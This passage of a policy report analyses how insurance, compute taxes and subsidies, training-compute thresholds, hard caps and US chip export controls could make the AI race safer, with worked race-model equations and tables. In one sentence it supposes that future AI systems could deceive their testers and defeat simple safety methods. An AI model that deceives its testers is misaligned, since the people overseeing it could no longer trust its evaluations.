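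Compulsory insurance brings the payment forward. With full cover, a fair premium would be 20 a year without the safety measure and 10 with it, so the company would save 10 by spending 5. This works only if the insurer can check whether the company has taken the measure. Otherwise the insurer would charge the same premium either way, and the company would save nothing by being careful. Insurance would then weaken the company's incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

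*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, set conditions for cover and pay for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to treat safety as box-ticking. Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because companies face little market penalty for those.

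Trout favours a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover these risks. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, although he states that it did not fund the research.

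Even a specialised insurer may not have enough money to cover harm of 10,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes supplementing mutual insurance with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs, and spreading any remaining liability across the industry. Nuclear power companies already have such a mutual. If ten developers worth 100 each had to share the liability, they could cover up to 10 percent of the harm instead of 1 percent, and they would have a reason to monitor one another.

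No arrangement can compensate anyone after human extinction. A premium or tax paid beforehand could still discourage companies from taking the risk, but somebody would have to estimate how large the risk is. The fair premium in the example is 2 at a yearly chance of 0.02 percent and 200, twice what the company is worth, at 2 percent. Insurers have little past experience to help them tell these cases apart. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have instead tried to exclude AI from companies' liability policies.

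### Developers in different countries

A tax that one country imposes alone can reduce the danger but leave that country worse off. Suppose developers A and B from the first table are in different countries, and only A's country imposes a tax of 30 on going fast. A then goes slowly whatever B does, and B goes fast. The probability of disaster falls from 40 to 25 percent, but A's payoff falls from 10 to −15, while B's rises from 10 to 65. A government that cared only about its own developer would not introduce the tax, even though both developers would earn 40 if both governments did. Fines for going fast have the same problem.

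Paying A 30 to go slowly would protect A's profits, but its country would still bear the loss because the money would come from taxpayers. Foreign competition is less of a problem for a subsidy that funds safety work without slowing the developer down. Such a subsidy would make A's systems safer but would not stop B from racing.

Liability depends on courts being able to collect damages. A court can seize assets that a foreign developer holds in the court's country, but it needs other countries' cooperation to seize the rest. An insurance requirement can reach further if every company, including foreign ones, must be insured to sell in the country. It would not bind a company that sells nothing there, or a foreign government's military programme.

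## Changing the price of compute

Taxing compute only requires counting chips or the calculations they perform, whereas a fine or a safety subsidy requires judging how carefully a developer worked. The effect of a compute tax on safety is harder to predict, because developers use compute both to make systems more capable and to make them safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows when expensive compute makes a race safer and when more dangerous.

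### Buying performance and safety

In their model, each player buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance work, X_p, and safety work, X_s. The results are

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

B and A measure how productive a player is at the two kinds of work, while β and α measure how much the output of each kind responds to more compute. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling performance compute doubles performance.

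The parameter θ measures the safety tax, the extra cost of making a more capable system safe. If performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same, safety, s, falls by about θ percent. A negative θ means better performance makes safety easier to achieve, which might happen if customers bought only safe systems. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

The number s is the odds that a player does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 correspond to a probability of 9 / (1 + 9), or 90 percent. A player's chance of winning, q, is its share of all players' total performance, so a player with twice the performance of its only rival wins two thirds of the time.

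The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every player d. If σ is the probability that no disaster occurs, a player expects

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_p + X_s).

In Jensen and colleagues' main case, every player can cause a disaster independently, so σ is the product of the players' probabilities of staying safe. In their alternative, only the winner can cause one, so σ is the average of those probabilities, weighted by each player's chance of winning. If two players perform equally and have 90 and 60 percent probabilities of staying safe, σ is 54 percent in the main case and 75 percent in the alternative.

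### When a higher price makes the race safer

Substituting the first production function into the second gives

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ).

If a player doubles its compute and divides it in the same proportions as before, s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, this factor is about 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and about 1.19 when θ is 0.5, so the extra compute makes the system less safe in the first case and safer in the second.

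With these values, doubling performance takes four times as much performance compute. Keeping the system equally safe then takes 2^(θ/α) times as much safety compute, or eight times as much when θ is 1.5 and twice as much when θ is 0.5.

A player buys each kind of compute until the last unit is worth only its price. For two identical players with independent risks, this gives

r × X_s = α × σ × (½ + d) / (1 + s)

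r × X_p = β × σ × [¼ − θ × (½ + d) / (1 + s)].

The price does not appear on the right of either equation. At any given level of safety, players therefore spend a fixed amount of money on each use, and doubling the price halves both purchases. Putting these purchases back into the formula for s leaves the price only in the factor

r^(θβ − α).

A higher price therefore raises safety only if θβ is greater than α, or

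θ > α / β.

The remaining terms depend on s itself, but they cannot reverse this result if α is at most 0.5 and θ is not negative. Jensen and colleagues find the same condition numerically for identical players under both ways of combining the risks.

For example, let α, β and d all be 0.5, and suppose each player starts with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. The probability that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. The equations give these probabilities of disaster after a change in price.

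| Change in price | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| All compute costs twice as much | 21.0% | 17.9% |
| All compute costs half as much | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| Only performance compute costs twice as much | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Only safety compute costs half as much | 15.5% | 16.8% |

When the safety tax is small, taxing all compute makes the race more dangerous. When the safety tax is large, making compute cheaper makes the race more dangerous, including when chip makers do it by improving their products. All the effects in the table are modest, even though the price doubles or halves.

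The last two rows extend the model to separate prices for performance compute and safety compute. Safety then depends on the performance price raised to the power θβ and on the safety price raised to the power −α. Taxing only performance compute therefore increases safety whenever θ is positive, and subsidising only safety compute increases it for any θ. A regulator that could separate the two uses would not need to know whether θ exceeds α / β.

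Safety research is difficult to separate from capability research. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this distinction is harder to draw than the one between training and inference, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. If developers could label any research as safety work, a discount for safety compute would apply to all research.

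### Subsidising one developer

Jensen and colleagues also consider a government or cloud provider that charges each player a different price. They find that a large enough subsidy to one player makes disaster as unlikely as desired. The rival can hardly compete, so the subsidised player no longer needs to focus on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

A smaller subsidy can increase the danger. The next table shows the earlier example with θ at 1.5 when one player gets a discount and the other pays the full price.

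| Discount for one player | Its chance of winning | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 56% | 19.3% |
| 90% | 69% | 18.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 15.2% |
| 99.9% | 89% | 11.1% |

At half price, both players take slightly less care than before. At a 99 percent discount, the subsidised player buys 54 times as much compute as it did originally and puts 89 percent of it into safety. More than half of the remaining danger then comes from the rival, which still has an 18 percent chance of winning. Even a very large subsidy can therefore fail to make disaster unlikely.

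Export controls on chips have a similar purpose, but they raise the price of compute for one side instead of lowering it for the other.

The case for backing a single leader depends on the prize being fixed. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold if developers also value better performance or earlier arrival for its own sake. A leader with no serious rival might then use its cheap compute to go faster.

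The model also leaves out the cost of the subsidy and any harm from concentrated power. It treats one company winning 89 percent of the time as no worse than two companies having equal chances. A government that feared abuse of that power would want stronger evidence of safety than the model requires, and perhaps conditions on how the winner could use its position. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such a contract could make a smaller subsidy worthwhile, but somebody would have to check that the developer kept its promise.

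### Which developer to favour

Jensen and colleagues model a government that can afford only a moderate subsidy, which halves the price of compute. One developer is twice as productive as its rival at turning compute into performance. If both developers can cause a disaster, the choice depends on θ.

When θ is low, subsidising the more productive player is worse than subsidising its rival, because both players would otherwise invest in safety and a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is moderately high, subsidising only the more productive player is best, because a longer lead relieves some of the pressure on it. When θ is higher still, giving no subsidy is best, and subsidising only the more productive player is next best.

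If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive player is better whenever θ is above −1. It would be worse only if a 1 percent improvement in performance raised the odds of safety by more than 1 percent.

Whether it is better to subsidise the more cautious developer depends on why it is cautious. Jensen and colleagues first define caution as believing that safety is hard to achieve. In their example, the true value of A is 10. One player knows this, while the other believes A is higher and so spends too little on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the well-informed player is always better when the other is extremely overconfident. When the other is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the overconfident player can be better.

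The paper gives no fixed gap at which the advice changes, because the gap depends on the other parameters. The rule for extreme overconfidence also fails if every player can cause a disaster, because helping the careful player win does not remove the danger from the careless one.

A developer might instead be cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, one player would lose twice as much as the other, and subsidising the less cautious player is safer at every value of θ shown. Jensen and colleagues explain that a less cautious player is more likely than a cautious one to cut corners when it falls behind. But if A is ten times as large and B is halved, subsidising the cautious player is better when θ is high.

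The players in the model want to win, and they value safety because in a disaster they would lose the prize and more. None of this applies to an organisation that cares only about safety.

### How much the condition can tell a regulator

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full model with a formula, so they had a computer repeatedly calculate each player's best response to the other until neither wanted to change. They tested each claim on many combinations of parameters and accepted it if it held in all of them. They call the claims robust observations about the model because an untested combination could still be an exception.

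The number of players is fixed in the model, but in practice a high price for compute could drive small developers out and a low price could attract new ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources becomes dangerous once the number of firms passes a critical level. A general compute subsidy that attracted enough new firms might therefore do harm even if θ were low.

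The players also know how large the safety tax is, except where the paper gives them different beliefs about safety. A government would need to know whether θ exceeds α / β just to choose between a general tax and a general subsidy. The answer could change as systems improve, because simple methods might make today's systems safe but fail on systems that can deceive their testers.

The paper's evidence on α comes from language-model experiments in 2021 and 2022. In one of them, helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models gained parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This suggests safety and performance may respond similarly to scale, but the experiment did not test the effect of devoting more compute to safety research or measure how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

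Gan assumes the returns to safety compute instead of measuring them. In his model, half of the usual progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of total compute. Quadrupling that share makes safety research 1.5 times as fast. Doubling a company's total compute makes capability research 41 percent faster but does not speed up safety research. Cheaper compute would then help capability more than safety. Gan also considers a version in which the compute-dependent half of safety research benefits from a larger total, which reduces that difference.

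### Taxes for revenue and taxes for delay

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing an AI tax before deciding what it is for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes three aims: discouraging harmful activity, sharing AI's costs and gains more fairly, and paying for oversight. Only the first aim requires developers to change their behaviour.

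In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) mainly study how governments could replace the revenue they would lose if AI displaced workers. They treat a compute tax as a tax on capital and advise against relying on it while people still account for most consumption, because it discourages investment in AI infrastructure. If a government wanted to slow AI development, reducing that investment would be the purpose of the tax.

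They prefer a tax on tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) that applies to final consumers and exempts businesses. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that such a tax is an ordinary sales tax on AI services. It would not directly raise the price of training a model. Gan reports that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so a tax on services could miss most of the company's compute use.

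A tax on services might even encourage research. If serving customers became less profitable, a company could move some of its chips to capability work. But the company might also have less money to buy chips, so the overall effect is uncertain.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for taxing tokens rather than calculations, or FLOPs. If a company learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, it pays half the FLOP tax although the output is worth as much as before. The same problem would weaken a FLOP tax meant to slow development, because better algorithms would let developers make the same progress while paying less tax. Tokens are not simple to tax either. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify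 a single token.

American proposals from 2026 mostly aim to raise money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge large AI companies the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

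The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax data centres' gross receipts at a few percent and remove several tax breaks for new data centres. The staff write that this would not end data centre development. According to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden has since released a draft that would also deny data centres the research tax credit.

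Taxes of this size would do little to slow a race. Even if a tax raised the price of all compute by 3 percent, the probability of disaster in the earlier example would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point, up or down depending on θ. Under Gan's earlier assumptions about compute, research would slow by only about 1.5 percent. Doubling the price would halve the compute a fixed budget could buy and slow research by 29 percent. Six months of growth in compute would make up that loss, so a tax would have to keep rising to keep research slow.

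A large tax would also affect uses of compute unrelated to the race. According to PYMNTS, the economist Pascual Restrepo objects that expensive compute would slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Taxing only the largest training projects would avoid much of this harm, though developers might split or relabel their work to escape the tax. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may also move their computing to places with lower taxes, including other countries.

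### Existing subsidies and compute for safety

Governments already subsidise compute through the tax system. Ramzanali (2026) writes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that preferential tax policies partly fund the AI boom. In the United States, for example, bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable income in the first year instead of over several years. In Jensen and colleagues' model, such a subsidy increases the danger if the safety tax is large, because it makes compute cheaper for every developer and every use.

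Denying bonus depreciation to AI data centres would probably have a small effect. Akin reports an estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year, while the Senate staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026.

A tax could instead pay for safety compute. Gan notes that Jones ended his 2025 paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, should fund safety research. This could help even if θ is below α / β, because the revenue would offset the effect of the higher price on safety work. The revenue would have to fund research that developers were not already planning to do. Otherwise, they could accept the subsidy and move their own safety budget elsewhere.

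The timing of the extra compute also matters. Gan compares two plans that reduce service to customers by the same amount and leave capability research at 50 percent of compute. In the first, safety research receives 14.8 percent throughout the critical period, and the probability of disaster falls from the assumed 75 percent to 57.7 percent. In the second, safety research receives 25.8 percent until systems have covered 30 percent of the capability range, and 5 percent after that. The second plan lowers the probability to 52.1 percent, because knowledge gained early protects every later system.

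The compute for safety could also come from capability research, as it might under a tax on training. Gan finds that the better source depends on whether the research chips can serve customers as soon as the critical period ends. If they can, slowing research delays a large benefit, so in his main case taking the compute from customers sacrifices less value. If they cannot, taking it from research sacrifices less. When extra services quickly lose their value to customers, research should give up some compute in both cases.

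## Compute thresholds, caps and export controls

A tax leaves developers free to buy as much compute as they can afford. Governments can instead regulate the amount, by placing legal obligations on large training runs, banning runs above a certain size, or controlling who may buy advanced chips. The European Union and three American states have imposed such obligations, and the United States also restricts chip exports. Caps on training runs appear mainly in treaty proposals.

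### Why governments can act on compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Compute is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and calculations. Finally, only a few companies design the chips, manufacture them, or build the machines that print the finest circuits, so a government can reach most of the market through those companies.

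Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. A later paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), says that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no regulator has an independent technical way to confirm them. Excludability is also limited, because a company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them in another country.

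### Measuring a training run

A regulator would start by finding the computers large enough to matter. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required cloud companies to report clusters linked by fast internal networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

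The next step is to estimate how much compute went into a particular model. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) describe a hardware-based method and an architecture-based one. In its usual form, the hardware-based method is

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved.

If 10,000 chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is 3.5 × 10^25. The architecture-based method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it learned from:

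operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 14.4 trillion tokens would also have used about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A large difference between the two estimates would suggest a mistake or a false report, although a developer that controls all the records could make the estimates match.

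### The thresholds in law

The European Union generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses a systemic risk. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois all have a threshold of 10^26 operations.

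| Law | Training compute | What crossing the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 operations | Duties for general-purpose models, including a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notifying the Commission, and assessing and reducing systemic risks |
| California and New York | More than 10^26 | Transparency, safety and reporting duties, which are heavier for large developers |
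| Illinois | More than 10^26 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large developers |

None of these is a cap. A developer that crosses the threshold may keep training, provided that it meets the duties.

In Europe, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice must include the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments to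 the AI Act postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI but not these duties.

Illinois imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold that California and New York use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws also cover developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

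A compute threshold mainly changes the behaviour of developers close to it. Suppose the duties it triggers cost $5 million a year, and a company plans a training run 10 percent above the threshold. If the compute above the threshold would earn the company only $3 million, it will shrink the run to avoid the duties. A company planning a run three times as large will pay the $5 million. Regulators should therefore expect some runs to stop just below the threshold for reasons unrelated to danger.

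### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C / g^t.

A capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^25 after 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and after 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

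| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples yearly | Operations needed if it improves sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 2.2 years, or between 1.4 and 3.9 years across that interval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes thresholds for an international pause, cites this estimate. The underlying data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous skill today could be different.

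The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, one of today's largest training runs would be only a sixteenth the size of the largest in two years. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are well behind the leaders. It also misses models that reach a once-dangerous capability with less compute. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the models that are far behind, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones.

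A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow, and Europe already faces this problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25. American states that set the threshold at 10^26 can expect a similar problem. Only a handful of models have crossed that level, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

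### Compute that the thresholds miss

Developers can also improve a model's performance after its initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and its developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. At run time, a model can generate a long chain of reasoning, or many candidate answers, before it replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that both methods have become more important relative to initial training.

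Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so a law that counts all training compute can include it. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of compute used for training. Run-time compute is a larger gap in the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on run-time compute.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters using 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Running the model takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 10^14 operations, and one that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses a hundred times as many and may be much better. After 500 million of these longer answers, the developer would have used 10^25 operations to run the model, but the training total would not have changed.

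Longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive, which limits how widely a developer can offer it. This limit offers little protection if the danger comes from a few uses, such as designing a weapon or automating the developer's own research.

*Beyond Training* also describes three ways to keep the counted total low without relying on run-time compute. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of earlier models, or expand an existing model instead of training a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds two more techniques, which are distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, and splitting training across several places so that no single operator has to report it.

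### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as imperfect, because most risks increase gradually and a threshold divides developers sharply. But a regulator needs a threshold it can measure, and the alternatives have their own problems. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. Cost changes with the price of chips, and a developer that owns its data centres can calculate it in several ways.

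A government can use compute to decide which developers to examine, because compute is known in advance, and then use tests to decide what those developers must do. Testing every model for dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but tests can miss unforeseen dangers, and developers usually run them after most of the training is over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold of 10^26 operations burdens only the few companies that can afford such a run, and they start one only once or twice a year. It also suggests supplying the newest chips only to developers that accept oversight, which would make evasion more costly.

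This defence is convincing for duties such as reporting and testing, where a mistake does little harm. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some extra paperwork, and the European Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold if it finds one, though finding one is difficult. The defence is much weaker for a cap, which would prevent harmless models above it from being built while leaving dangerous models below it legal.

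### What a hard cap delays

Four of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, or from one hundredth to ten times the threshold at which American states regulate training runs.

Suppose the leading developers use 10^26 operations today, and a dangerous capability would take 10^28 with current methods. If efficiency triples each year and training runs grow fourfold, they will reach it in 1.9 years. With a cap at 10^26, they need a hundredfold improvement in efficiency alone, which takes 4.2 years, so the cap delays the capability by about 2.3 years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the delay is only about 1.1 years. To keep the capability out of reach permanently, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency improved.

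The cap could also change how fast efficiency improves. Developers that could not train larger models would have more chips and staff for finding better methods, which might speed up progress. But the benefits of some methods may be visible only in very large runs, so a cap could also slow progress.

A cap applies to every developer, so none falls behind its rivals by obeying it. It removes the advantage of spending more on a single training run, but developers can still compete through better algorithms, which rivals and regulators find harder to observe than data centres. A cap may also let laggards catch up with the leader, since they can keep increasing their compute until they reach it. In the Armstrong model with public information, a narrower gap between teams makes them take less care over safety.

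### Unused chips and a sudden jump

Developers would probably keep buying chips during a cap to serve customers. Under Gan's assumption that a company's compute doubles every six months, it would have 64 times as much after three years. The company could switch these chips to training as soon as the cap ended. If its largest permitted run was 10^26 operations, its next could be 6.4 × 10^27.

Once the cap is lifted, developers might make in a single step an increase that would otherwise have taken about six doublings. They would lose the chance to test a new model after each doubling and spot problems early, and would face much of the postponed step risk at once. Three years of safety research might still make the jump safer than the gradual path, but that depends on whether findings from smaller models apply to much larger ones.

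Raising the cap gradually avoids the jump but can take years. If the regulator doubles the cap every three months while companies' compute keeps doubling every six, the cap catches up after another three years. If companies stop adding chips, it takes 18 months. Announcing the schedule in advance would also reduce companies' incentive to stockpile chips for when the cap ends.

Some proposals limit the speed of a computing cluster as well as the size of a run. Two proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would allow runs of up to 10^27 operations but limit clusters to 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, the largest permitted run would take 3.2 years on the slower cluster and 116 days on the faster one. A speed limit also reduces the jump somewhat, because companies would have to connect their chips into larger clusters before using them all in one run.

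### A limit on one side only

Export controls restrict a rival's compute but not that of the home country's developers. In race models, they mainly widen the leader's lead. In the Armstrong model with public information and full enmity, widening the gap between two states from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster from 70 to 50 percent.

The benefit disappears if the controls make the two states hostile enough. If controls widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of disaster rises from 40 to 50 percent. A lead also does little for safety if several companies in the leading country are in a close race with one another. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile laggard that sees no chance of catching up may gamble on technology it barely understands.

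The time lag created by a compute gap depends on growth rates as well as the size of the gap. If algorithmic efficiency triples and both sides' compute quadruples each year, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same algorithms is only 11 months behind. If controls stop the laggard's compute from growing, it needs 2.1 years to match what the leader can do today, and by then the leader will be much further ahead. Controls that slow growth year after year therefore matter more than a single large cut. If the laggard's compute keeps growing and scarcity leads its engineers to use compute twice as efficiently, the lag shrinks from 11 months to about eight.

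### The American rules

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Chip companies responded by designing products just inside the limits, much as developers might train models just below a compute threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market under the 2022 rules (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). When the government banned the H800 as well, Nvidia produced the slower H20.

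In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip imports for most countries. Each could import up to 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Large cloud companies with special authorisation were exempt. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

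The United States has loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, has reviewed licence applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers, and requires an independent laboratory to test the chips first. The bureau still presumes that it will refuse licences for more advanced chips.

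A rule on rented compute, published in November 2026, requires chip exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26, so the limit is far below what a leading developer uses.

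Linked data centres count together, and the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to a restricted company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because the agency considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had asked Congress for wider powers.

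Controls have also applied to finished models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including people working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

### What the controls have done

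The clearest effect of export controls is on the number of chips. In a letter reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, an American congressman estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 of one of its main AI chips in 2025. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors that year. The congressman was arguing for stricter rules and assumed Huawei's production would not grow, but even a large error in the estimate would leave a wide gap.

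Chinese demand for advanced AI chips is strong. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200-class chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved about 879,000, according to figures from Congress reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approvals included 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, which could together perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. Very few of the approved chips had arrived by July, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

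These numbers don't measure how much American controls alone reduced Chinese computing power, because China was also limiting purchases. Chinese officials told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). They also considered requiring buyers to purchase a share of Chinese chips.

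Beijing's policy is part of a wider move to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. Chinese companies have put more work into their own chips since 2022, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's as increasingly serviceable, though still behind Nvidia's. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports a letter in which the same congressman said that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would be a step backwards.

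The Trump administration argues that selling chips to China weakens Chinese companies' incentive to catch up with Nvidia. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted in iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, replies that China could receive about 2 million advanced chips under the January rule, as much compute as a typical leading American AI company owned at the time.

An export ban could leave a country with less compute at first but more later, if it speeds up domestic chip production. Suppose a country produces 1 unit of compute this year. If its production doubles every year under a ban, it will have 31 units in total after five years and 63 after six. If it can import 4 units a year without the ban, but its own production grows by only 50 percent annually, it will have about 33 units after five years and 45 after six. Selling it chips therefore gives it more total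 compute for the first five years and less from the sixth onwards. People who expect the dangerous period of AI development within a few years have a stronger case for restricting sales, at least if they want to keep the leader ahead.

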